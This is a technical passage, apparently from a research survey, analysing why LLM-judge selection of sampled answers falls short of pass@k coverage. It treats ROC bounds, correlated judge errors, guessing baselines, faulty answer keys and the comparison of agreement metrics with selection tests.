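The ceiling on judge-selected accuracy depends on the odds that an accepted candidate is correct. Before judging, a candidate's odds of being correct are p to 1 − p. If the judge accepts a fraction t of correct candidates and a fraction f of wrong ones, acceptance multiplies those odds by t/f. At p = 0.01 the odds start at 1 to 99, so t/f must be 99 for an accepted candidate to be right half the time. At p = 0.001, t/f must be 999. If a judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones, only about 8% of the candidates it accepts at p = 0.001 would be correct.

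Real judges can be much less strict than that. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested a judge on grade-school word problems, and it accepted 96% of correct solutions and 35% of wrong ones. If those rates also held on a problem with p = 0.01, an accepted solution would have only a 2.7% chance of being correct. But the rates are averages over problems, and a judge may do better or worse where correct answers are rare.

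In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out that if a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted candidates, the weak model can't catch up through more sampling. Problems that need many attempts before a candidate passes also tend to be harder, so the candidates that finally pass are more often wrong. When they applied a realistic penalty for each wrong answer returned, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for sampling itself.

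### Graded scores

Most judges give more than two scores, so turning a score into an accept-or-reject verdict requires a threshold. Each threshold has its own t and f, and plotting t against f for every threshold gives the judge's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the judge rejects everything, to the top right, where it accepts everything. It is a straight diagonal if the judge scores at random, and it bows towards the top left if the judge does better than that.

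Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for a single problem, p and the ROC curve fully determine the accuracy of best-of-k selection. Writing t(f) for the height of the curve at f, the accuracy is

1 − (1 − p) k ∫₀¹ [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t(f))]ᵏ⁻¹ df

The integral is over the possible scores of a wrong candidate, each expressed as the share f of wrong candidates that score higher. The bracketed expression is the chance that another candidate scores lower, and raising it to the power k − 1 gives the chance that all the others do. Multiplying by k(1 − p) accounts for every wrong candidate that might win. A perfect judge has t(f) = 1 everywhere, so the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

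With two candidates, the improvement over a single attempt is 2p(1 − p)(A − ½), where A is the area under the ROC curve, or the chance that the judge scores a random correct candidate above a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Selection from a small pool therefore depends on how well the judge separates right from wrong overall.

In a very large pool, the winner's score is close to the highest the judge ever gives, so only the bottom left corner of the ROC curve matters. If the curve starts at the corner with slope s, accuracy tends to

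ps / (ps + 1 − p)

This is the earlier formula for accepted candidates, with s in place of t/f. The limit is 100% only if some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one, which makes the curve start above the corner.

Two judges can produce the same accuracy with two candidates and very different accuracy with many. Suppose one judge accepts correct candidates at a rate of t = 0.9 and incorrect ones at a rate of f = 0.1, while another has t = 0.801 and f = 0.001. Both have an area of 0.9 under the ROC curve. On a problem where each candidate has a probability p = 0.01 of being correct, both judges raise accuracy from 1.0% to 1.8% with two candidates. In a large enough pool, the first judge reaches 8.3% and the second 89.0%.

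Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a judge's accuracy levels off below 100%, then for any fixed k, other judges can match its results with up to k candidates to within any margin of error, yet have accuracy that tends to 0% or to 100% as the pool grows. Selection results from small pools therefore can't be safely extrapolated to large ones. In their experiments, several judges performed almost identically on one GSM8K question with up to three candidates and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, judges with 4 and 32 billion parameters did equally well in small pools but differed clearly in larger ones.

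The shape of the ROC curve also determines whether accuracy on a problem can fall as samples increase. Dorner and colleagues show that it never falls if the curve is concave, meaning that its slope only decreases from left to right. The judge in the earlier ten-candidate example, which ranked a wrong candidate first, has a curve that is not concave.

They also compared best-of-k with rejection sampling, which draws candidates until one scores above a threshold. For concave curves, rejection sampling is at least as accurate for the same average number of candidates. Both methods converge to the same accuracy, so best-of-k is not the cause of the limit on judge-selected accuracy.

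### More samples do not identify the right one

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that a selector is not guaranteed to learn anything about correctness from extra candidates, even when correct candidates are plentiful. Suppose a problem has ten possible answers, nine of them acceptable, and the model produces all ten equally often, whichever one is bad. A random candidate is acceptable 90% of the time, so coverage is close to perfect after a few attempts. But the selector can't identify the bad answer from how often each one appears.

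A selector that uses only the candidates can't do better than chance at telling a good answer from a bad one. To beat chance on answers 3 and 7, it would have to pick 7 more than half the time when 3 is bad, and 3 more than half the time when 7 is bad. But the samples look the same in both cases, so its probability of picking each answer is also the same, and the two probabilities can't both exceed one half. To do better, it needs information from elsewhere, such as the result of running a program, a proof check or knowledge gained in training.

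The proof covers an artificial case in which every answer is equally common. Majority vote works on many real problems because the correct answer is often more common than any single wrong one, so the samples carry information about which answer is correct. Whether the correct answer is the most common depends on the model and the problem, and high coverage doesn't imply that it is.

When a judge does have some information, repetition can in principle make a weak preference reliable. Sunkaraneni and colleagues consider a judge that compares a correct candidate with a wrong one and picks the correct one with probability at least ½ + σ, where σ is the judge's edge. If it votes r times on a pair and the votes are independent, the majority picks the wrong candidate with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). A pool of k candidates has fewer than k² such pairs, so the probability that the majority is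 wrong on any of them is at most k²e^(−2rσ²). If the majority is right on all of them, every correct candidate beats every wrong one, so the candidate with the most wins is correct.

Their full bound also allows a separate judge to screen each candidate m times before the comparisons. This judge never rejects a correct candidate and rejects a wrong one with probability at least β each time. The chance of returning a wrong candidate, or none, is then at most

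P(no correct candidate in the pool) + k²(1 − β)ᵐ e^(−2rσ²)

Sampling reduces the first term and judging reduces the second. If the screening judge rejects correct candidates with probability γ per call, the bound grows by mγ, so extra screening can eventually do harm.

Without any screening, a judge that is right 60% of the time on every such pair has an edge of 0.1. The bound then guarantees a selection error below 1% with 439 votes per pair for a pool of 8, and 691 for a pool of 100. The votes per pair grow only with the logarithm of the pool size, although the number of pairs grows with its square. So a small edge would be enough to keep selection accuracy close to coverage as the pool grows, but it would take a lot of computation.

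This bound is consistent with the fixed ceiling of the accept-or-reject judge because the ceiling applies when each candidate gets one verdict, while the bound assumes that another verdict brings new information. If the earlier judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 accepts a candidate only when three independent verdicts all favour it, the acceptance rates become 0.729 for correct candidates and 0.001 for incorrect ones. At p = 0.01, an accepted candidate is then correct 88.0% of the time instead of 8.3%. If the judge always repeats its first verdict, the figure stays at 8.3%.

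### Errors that a judge repeats

Separate calls to a judge on the same pair can be statistically independent, just as repeated attempts at one problem are. But the bound also requires the judge to have a better than 50% chance of being right on every pair of a correct and a wrong candidate, which an average accuracy above 50% doesn't guarantee. Two judges could both average 60% on a test with one vote per pair but differ in how much they gain from more votes. If the first has a 60% chance of being right on every pair, a majority of 101 votes is right 98% of the time. If the second is always right on 60% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 60% however many votes are taken.

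Repeated votes by one judge thus have a modal ceiling too, set by the judge's most common verdict on each pair. Current judges seem to be close to the second, consistent kind. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has the largest repetition test, in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 reports by AI agents eight times, with identical input each time. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. If each verdict had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all eight would be right in only 43% of cases, and they would almost never all be wrong.

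*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found somewhat more variation when Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts ten times. The verdicts were unanimous on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten, two runs gave different verdicts about a third of the time. Repeating the comparison can help with close calls like these.

Neither experiment shows how many of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. Accuracy measurements are more informative, and they show that repeated judging brings small gains that soon stop. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations instead of one raised a judge's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random variation in the score but leaves any consistent bias unchanged. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reached the same conclusion about majority votes by a single judge. Gains were also small and stopped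 early in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' software experiment. With 1, 3, 5 and 15 votes per pair, the selector solved 75.48%, 76.16%, 76.19% and 75.89% of tasks, while coverage was 79.0%.

Using different judges should help if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority label from 100 people. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the panel scored about 94%. The actual panel scored 72.0%, and its best single member scored 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

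Kohli converts the correlation between judges' errors into an effective number of votes, using the formula that Bay and Yearick use for repeated attempts. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. An unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous questions that people also disagree on. Kohli allowed for this by grouping questions by how much the human labels varied, but the grouping explained at most 13.5% of the shortfall on this dataset. The effective number of votes was also about two on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

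Different kinds of judge can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors from a decision model, an alternative to language-model judges, and gave the same cases to three language models. The language models repeated 81, 80 and 81 of the errors. If errors were independent, they would have repeated about half. The sample favours shared mistakes because it consists of errors the decision model made with high confidence. Some of the reference labels may also depart from the written criteria, and judges that follow the criteria would all be marked wrong in those cases.

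The bound is therefore sound, but its conditions are unlikely to hold across a whole benchmark. Repeated votes reduce only the part of a judge's error that varies from call to call. If the judge consistently prefers the wrong candidate in a pair, more votes make that candidate more likely to win.

### Why a wider gap does not mean a worse judge

For the judge with f = 0.1, the acceptance rates for correct and wrong candidates stay the same as k increases, but the gap grows from 0 to 91.7 points. An imperfect judge of constant quality should therefore produce a widening gap, so the widening is not evidence that the judge does worse in larger pools.

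Recovery does not solve this problem. For the same judge, recovery over a random candidate falls from 55% at k = 10 to 12% at k = 100 and 7% at k = 1,000. Coverage keeps rising after the judge's accuracy has reached its ceiling, so the judge achieves a smaller share of the possible gain.

The MATH results are also compatible with a constant judge. Suppose the 20 or so problems that coverage gained after 100 samples had success rates around 1 in 1,000, and the judge accepted correct candidates 50 times as often as wrong ones. About 5% of accepted candidates would then be correct, so the selector would solve about one of the 20 problems, which matches its actual gain. That gain is a net figure and may hide losses on other problems, so this does not establish the judge's real acceptance rates. It does show that a judge can distinguish correct candidates from wrong ones fairly well and still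 add almost nothing on the problems that coverage gains only after many samples.

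## Separating a weak judge from other causes of the gap

The pool of sampled answers and the answer key also affect the size of the gap. Coverage may include lucky guesses or answers marked correct by mistake, and some pools contain almost nothing to choose between. Researchers can check for these problems in a pool they have already graded, then change the judge while keeping the pool the same.

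### Coverage from guessing

A program that picks one of four options at random, without reading the question, is right 25% of the time. Its coverage over k samples is 1 − 0.75ᵏ, which is 94.4% at k = 10 and 99.0% at k = 16. Nothing in the candidates shows which picks are correct, so a judge can beat 25% only by answering the questions itself. If it can't, the gap at k = 10 is 69.4 points, and none of it comes from the judge failing to recognise good work.

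Real models combine knowledge with guessing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes a simple case in which a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the problems and guesses on the rest, with probability c of being right. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c. A signal computed from the model's own output, such as how often its answers agree, can at best rank every known answer above every wrong one. It can't do better than chance at ranking a lucky guess above an unlucky one, so the area under its ROC curve is at most

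1 − (1 − K)c / (2a)

Suppose a model gets 55% accuracy on four-option questions and guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. It then knows the answer to 40% of the questions (K = 0.4), and 27% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. A selector with no knowledge of its own can't distinguish those guesses from wrong answers, so the area under its ROC curve can't exceed 0.86. With ten candidates per question, coverage would be 96.6%, but the selector's accuracy would stay at 55%.

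Eight models stayed within this bound on both GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each) and MMLU-Pro (up to ten options each). This doesn't prove they guess in this way, because a weak signal would also stay within the bound. The bound doesn't apply to a judge that can work out the answer independently.

Guessing can inflate coverage even on problems that aren't multiple-choice. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, suspected that many answers in MATH come from a small set of common values. They counted the answers to the benchmark's training problems and submitted the same k most frequent answers for each of the 128 test problems that Brown and colleagues had used.

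| 1,000 attempts per problem | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 1,000 samples from Llama-3-70B | 97% |
| 10 samples from Llama-3-70B, then the 990 most common training answers | 91% |
| The 1,000 most common training answers | 73% |

Yona and colleagues rescale coverage so that guessing scores 0 and solving everything scores 1:

(coverage − guessing coverage) / (1 − guessing coverage)

Llama-3-70B scored 0.89 at 1,000 attempts. Every tested model from Pythia, an older family of small open models, scored below zero. Brown and colleagues had reported that Pythia-160M's coverage on these problems rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, but blind guessing reaches 73% with 1,000.

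They also read ten Pythia-12B solutions with correct final answers and found wrong reasoning in nine. One solution, to a problem about two cyclists, derived 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which happened to be the right number of miles.

The guessing baseline has an advantage over a model because its k answers are all different, while a model repeats itself. A model may also reason its way to an answer that guessing would have found. Most of the correct Llama-3-8B solutions that Brown and colleagues read on GSM8K were sound. But the mixed strategy in the table, which follows ten samples from Llama-3-70B with 990 blind guesses, came close to the model's own coverage. Drawing another 990 samples from the model instead covered only six points more. If the gap on MATH widens over that range, someone needs to check that the correct answers found after the tenth sample come from sound reasoning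 before attributing the widening to a weak judge.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A stricter measure of coverage counts a candidate as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, call this CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer. They used it to compare a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Such training makes a single attempt more accurate, but the original model often catches up in coverage when both make many attempts. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained version stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024, which suggests that flawed reasoning accounted for much of the original model's coverage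 at large numbers of attempts.

An 8-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning, and Wen and colleagues checked its reliability by hand. Recognizing flawed reasoning is difficult for a model grader, as it is for the judge, so the answer key can contain errors. Coverage counts a problem as solved if the grader approves even one solution, so the chance of wrongly counting a problem rises as the pool grows. If the grader wrongly approves 1% of solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, a pool containing 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one wrong approval.

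Strict grading can also remove good solutions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 solutions that had a correct answer but at least one error in the reasoning. Eight of the errors were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only the remaining two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. The contrast with Pythia-12B suggests that the share of lucky successes varies widely between models and question sets. A hand check therefore has to use solutions from the pool under study, and is most useful on problems with few correct candidates.

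*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) offers a cheaper check that needs no reading. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Coverage is a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ

The average threshold under these weights is 1/(k + 1), or about 1% at k = 100. On questions with four options, a threshold well above 25% removes most of the successes from random guessing. But it also removes problems that a model solves rarely but by sound reasoning, which are the main reason to sample many times.

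### Faulty keys and noisy references

Wrong answer keys can create a gap even when the judge is perfect. In the gambler problem from GSM8K, the correct answer is $3.50, but the key has $3. As long as no candidate answer is $3, the problem counts as unsolved in both curves and adds nothing to the gap. Once the pool is large enough to include an answer of $3, coverage counts the problem as solved, but a judge that correctly picks $3.50 is marked wrong. The resulting gap would grow with k and could become as large as the share of problems with faulty keys.

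One faulty reference answer in 128 problems can account for at most 0.8 points of the 57-point gap on MATH, which is negligible. An error of that size matters more on a benchmark where the best selectors are only a few points below coverage.

A grader that sometimes passes wrong solutions has a similar effect, because a good judge that rejects one of these false passes appears to have missed a correct answer. The formula for an accept-or-reject judge applies to such a grader too. Suppose it passes every correct solution and one wrong solution in 1,000. On a problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts, 9% of the passing solutions are wrong. That share rises to 50% at a success rate of 0.1%, and to 91% at 0.01%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies false passes in the selection of training examples for mathematical reasoning, likewise found more of them among problems that needed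 more attempts before anything passed. These problems are the last to count towards coverage as attempts increase, so their supposedly correct candidates need the most checking.

Some tasks are scored against a rating instead of a right answer. Errors in the ratings then inflate the score of an oracle that picks the highest-rated candidate. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and each rating has random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest rating will be about 1.5 points above the candidates' true quality on average, so the oracle seems to gain 1.5 points even though choosing among these candidates can't improve quality.

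This effect is called the winner's curse. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) measured it for an oracle that chose among models instead of candidates. The researchers trained five versions of a vision-language model, changing only the random seed, and sampled 16 answers per version to each of 240 geometry problems. A version covered a problem if at least two of its 16 answers were correct. Choosing the version with the best results on each problem appeared to cover 11.3 points more than the best single version.

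Cakiroglu and colleagues then shuffled the outcomes for each problem among the five versions, which removed any real difference between them. The apparent gain was still 9.6 points on average. When they chose versions using eight of the answers and scored them on the other eight, only 2.0 points remained. Their tests would detect a real gain of about five points only half the time, so a small advantage is still possible. Researchers who grade candidates with ratings can do the same by collecting two independent ratings for each candidate, using one to make the oracle's choice and the other to score it.

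### Pools with little to choose between

A narrow gap can also be misleading, because a selector has little effect when all the candidates agree. Hu (2026) found this on GPQA-Diamond in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*. A Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters answered each question five times in each of three rounds, which produced 594 pools. In 520 pools (87.54%), all five candidates had the same letter. The first candidate was correct in 283 pools (47.64%), and at least one candidate was correct in 301 (50.67%). Perfect selection could therefore add only 18 correct answers, or 3.03 percentage points, over always taking the first candidate.

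Random guessing would have reached 76.3% coverage with five attempts, far more than the model did, even though a single answer from the model was nearly twice as likely to be correct as a random guess. The model usually repeated its mistakes, so its low coverage reflects its consistency as well as its knowledge.

Hu takes the first candidate as the baseline and divides a selector's effect into gains and losses. A problem is recoverable if the baseline answer is wrong but another candidate is correct. A signal is available if the judge produces something usable, such as a verdict that a program can read. The selector's net gain in accuracy is

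P(recoverable and signal available) × q − P(baseline correct and signal available) × h

Among recoverable problems with a signal, q is the share on which the selector picks a correct candidate. Among problems with a signal and a correct baseline answer, the harm rate, h, is the share on which the selector switches to a wrong answer. If there is no signal, the selector keeps the baseline answer. A judge that gives usable verdicts on a random half of the problems therefore has half the effect, good or bad, of one that gives them on every problem.

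Hu also calculates the two rates over all recoverable problems and all correct baselines, including cases where the selector fell back on the first candidate, so availability needs no separate term. This form can be applied to the GPQA results for two language models acting as judges.

| | Judge from the same model family | Smaller judge from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable pools answered correctly | 5 of 18 (27.8%) | 6 of 18 (33.3%) |
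| Correct baselines replaced by a wrong answer | 15 of 283 (5.3%) | 20 of 283 (7.1%) |
| Net change in correct answers | −10 | −14 |
| Net change in accuracy | −1.68 points | −2.36 points |

For the same-family judge, the calculation is

(18/594) × (5/18) − (283/594) × (15/283) = 5/594 − 15/594 = −1.68 points

The first candidate was correct on 283 problems, and the selector could improve on it in only 18 others. Even a judge that chose a correct answer on all 18 would lower accuracy if its harm rate, the share of the 283 correct answers it replaced with wrong ones, exceeded 18/283, or 6.4%. The smaller judge's harm rate was above that limit. Majority vote also lost ten correct answers compared with the first candidate.

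The harm rates understate how often these judges did harm when it was possible. A selector can do harm only when the candidates disagree, which happened in 74 pools. Eighteen of those were recoverable, so at most 56 had a correct first candidate that the judge could replace with a wrong one. The same-family judge did so in 15 pools, or at least 27% of the cases where it was possible.

This suggests that the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones on these questions, but the evidence is only 20 changed outcomes. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 15 would occur about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because the three rounds used the same 198 questions.

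The same-family judge missed 13 of the 18 recoverable pools and harmed 15 others, for a gap of 28 pools, or 4.7 points. This raw gap is much smaller than the one on MATH, and would give a very different impression of the judge than its recovery over the first candidate, which is −56%.

The lack of choice on GPQA-Diamond depends partly on the model. With a weaker 9-billion-parameter model, all the answers were identical in 94.44% of the pools, and only 0.67% of the pools were recoverable. Different sampling settings could also produce more varied pools.

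*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares selectors only on pools with both correct and wrong candidates, so that selectors always have a choice. Each pool has 32 candidates for one problem. On 3,483 such problems from Countdown, a number puzzle, majority vote picked a wrong answer for 24.7% and the paper's trained selector for 3.1%. When selection can't improve the result on any problem in a set, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* treats recovery as undefined rather than zero, because zero would suggest that the judge had failed.

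It also helps to sort the remaining failures by cause. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) calls a failed run coverage-bound if it never produced a correct solution. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment where selection reached 76.4%, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that 89% of the unsolved tasks had no working patch among the eight candidates, so a better judge could have helped with only the other 11%.

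### Changing the judge on a fixed pool

The problems, the candidates and the judge's task all differ between benchmarks, so any of them could cause a difference in a judge's results. If the candidate pool stays fixed, coverage can't change, and any change in the gap comes from the selection.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues did this with eight saved patches from Qwen3.6-27B for each of the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The same model judged the patches in pairs. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a win only when the two verdicts agreed. They gave the judge the issue description and the two patches in one condition, and also let it consult the project's full code repository in the other.

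| | Issue and patches only | With repository access |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Ties between a correct and a wrong patch | 32% | 33% |
| Correct verdicts when there was no tie | 56% | 63% |
| Edge over chance | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Tasks solved | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| Raw gap in points | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Recovery | 24% | 40% |

The judge's edge over chance is (1 − tie rate) × (accuracy without ties − ½), which gives a tie half credit. Repository access barely changed how often the judge reached a decision, but it made the decisions more accurate, so at least part of the original gap came from missing information. A patch can look reasonable by itself and still conflict with code elsewhere in the project, and a judge that sees only the patch cannot detect the conflict.

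The recovery figures depend heavily on the baseline. Both figures imply that a single candidate solves about 63.2% of the tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, the average for a Qwen3.6-27B pool with the same coverage is 66.4%, and with that baseline, repository access would raise recovery from about 5% to 25%. With either baseline, the gain is a modest 13 of the 500 tasks, and each judgement took much longer with repository access.

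A fixed pool can also reveal a judge that does not distinguish correct candidates from wrong ones. When Qwen3.6-27B had to accept or reject single patches, it accepted 94% of the correct ones and 96% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a patch worked.

In other cases a judge consistently applies the wrong criterion. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used CommonGen, a task in which a model writes a sentence that includes a list of required concepts, and scored each sentence by whether it included them all. The first of five candidates succeeded 80.5% of the time. Selecting among the five by pairwise comparison lowered this to 73.0%, because the judge's preferences did not match the scoring rule. When a selector does this much worse than taking the first candidate, changing the criterion is more promising than collecting more votes.

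### Artificial judges with known error rates

To decide whether a gap is larger than a reasonable judge would leave, researchers can compare the real judge with artificial ones. A program takes the graded pool, accepts each correct candidate with probability t and each wrong one with probability f, and picks at random among those it accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, ran such simulations on the correctness records that Brown and colleagues had released, and compared them with an exact formula. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the judge accepts a candidate, selection accuracy on a problem with success rate p is

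(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)

The first factor is the upper limit for a judge that accepts or rejects candidates, and the second is the chance that it accepts at least one. If the judge rejects them all, the selector returns nothing.

The artificial judge faces the same mix of easy and hard problems as the real one, which makes the comparison fair. Take a benchmark where the model solves half of the problems in 50% of its attempts and the other half in 1%. In very large pools coverage is close to 100%, and selection accuracy approaches these limits:

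| Artificial judge | Problems with p = 0.5 | Problems with p = 0.01 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts right and wrong candidates equally often | 50.0% | 1.0% | 25.5% |
| t = 0.9, f = 0.1 | 90.0% | 8.3% | 49.2% |
| t = 0.9, f = 0.01 | 98.9% | 47.6% | 73.3% |

A real judge whose selection accuracy levels off at 49% on this benchmark leaves a gap of 51 points. It performs about as well as an artificial judge that correctly labels about 90% of correct candidates and about 90% of incorrect ones, so it is better than chance.

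In these simulations, two copies of the same wrong solution can get different verdicts. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) built more realistic artificial judges for 28 programming problems. The researchers sampled 512 programs per problem from Qwen3-8B and used the full set of tests to identify the wrong ones. Three judges used small subsets of tests, chosen to reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong programs, and a fourth accepted every program. A model generated some of the tests, and the researchers kept a generated test only if all the correct programs gave the same output on it, so that it would rarely reject a correct program.

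Yoshiyama and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were correct, which is the expected accuracy of picking one of them at random. Sampling more programs helped mainly when the judge was strict. This fits the formula, because a lenient judge nearly always accepts something even in a small pool and is therefore already close to its ceiling. For a problem with p = 0.1 and a judge that never rejects a correct program, the formula gives these ceilings:

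| Wrong programs rejected | Ceiling on selection accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 25% | 12.9% |
| 50% | 18.2% |
| 75% | 30.8% |

Even a judge that removes three quarters of the wrong programs would return a wrong one more than two times out of three.

Real judges differ from artificial ones in ways that affect the comparison. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language-model judges, so judges accept some wrong answers far more often than their average error rate suggests. Judges may also score every candidate higher on easy problems. On SWE-bench Verified, the area under the ROC curve was 0.79 when Iyengar pooled scores from all tasks but 0.75 within a task, and only score differences within a task help a selector choose. If a real judge does worse than an artificial one with the same average error rates, its errors are probably concentrated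 on particular problems or particular wrong answers.

### Patterns and likely causes

Several causes can operate at once, so the table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern. A rescue is a switch from a wrong baseline answer to a correct one.

| Coverage | Selection accuracy | Harm | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the guessing baseline at the same k | Close to a single attempt | About as many harms as rescues | Lucky guesses |
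| Rises late, on problems with very few passing candidates | Flat, but some picks graded wrong turn out to be right | Partly an artefact of grading | Faulty key or lenient grader |
| Falls sharply when one rating chooses and another scores | Close to the baseline | Small and inconsistent | Noise in the reference ratings |
| Barely above the baseline because most candidates agree | At or just below the baseline | Low rate, but more harms than rescues | Too little choice in the pool |
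| Low, with little gain from more samples | Close to coverage | Low | Generator rarely finds a correct answer |
| Far above guessing, with sound solutions | Far below coverage, but improves with a better-informed judge | Fewer harms than missed rescues | Weak or poorly informed judge |
| Far above the baseline | Clearly below the baseline | High | Judge prefers something other than correctness |

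## Selection tests compared with agreement scores

Researchers usually evaluate a judge by measuring how well its scores or preferences agree with reference labels. This takes less work than a selection test, which needs a graded pool of candidates for every problem. The extra work is worthwhile only if a judge can agree well with the labels and still choose badly.

### Correlation and pair accuracy

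One common agreement score is the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels, taken over all responses to all prompts. It is 1 when the scores rise in a straight line with the labels, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Because the calculation mixes responses to different prompts, a judge can get a higher correlation by giving higher scores on prompts that tend to get better responses. This doesn't help with selection, where every candidate answers the same prompt.

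The two kinds of agreement can be separated by splitting each score into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average. The global correlation G is then

G = P√(JL) + W√((1 − J)(1 − L))

Here P is the correlation between the judge's prompt averages and those of the labels. W, the within-prompt correlation, is the correlation between the judge's and the labels' deviations from those averages. J is the share of the variance in the judge's scores that comes from differences between prompts, and L is the same share for the labels. Only W concerns the choice among candidates.

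A judge can have a high global correlation without distinguishing between candidates for the same prompt. Suppose 81% of the variance in the labels comes from differences between prompts, and a judge gives every response the average label for its prompt. Its global correlation is √0.81 = 0.9, but all the candidates for a prompt tie, so the selector picks at random.

Another common score is pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the better of two responses to the same prompt. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes the differences between prompts. For candidates from one pool, pair accuracy equals the area under the judge's ROC curve. It therefore determines the gain from choosing between two candidates but, as shown earlier, not the gain in larger pools.

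*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that ArmoRM, the reward model that Brown and colleagues used on MATH, scored the correct solution higher in 71% of pairs containing a correct and a wrong solution to the same MATH problem. This is clearly better than chance, but in Brown and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of both selectors that used ArmoRM's scores levelled off far below coverage. The two experiments used different generators, and the pair test left out most problems on which fewer than 10% of the solutions were correct, where selection is hardest.

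### Five thousand Chatbot Arena prompts

Landesberg measured agreement and selection for the same judge on the same responses. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four ordinary responses. Two came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with quality labels released with the data.

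| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Prompts on which the judge picked the best response | 31.6% |
| Recovery over a random candidate | 21.0% |

If no labels tie, a random pick from four responses finds the best one 25% of the time, so the judge did only a little better than chance. The 95% interval for recovery is 18.9% to 23.3%.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The within-prompt term in the formula is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The other 0.41 of the global correlation came from agreement about prompts. A judge with no ability to compare responses to the same prompt would still have had a global correlation of 0.41, and a perfect within-prompt correlation would have raised it only to 0.63.

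The global correlation can also improve while selection barely changes. Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five judges with a rule that never reverses the order of two scores, so it can't move a good candidate above a bad one. The judges' global correlations rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 points.

The same five judges, tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts, also provide some evidence in favour of agreement scores.

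| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The global correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does. The within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini, although the differences between those two are small. The global correlation would therefore have worked well for choosing among these judges, but it would have been much less useful for estimating how far the chosen judge fell short of perfect selection.

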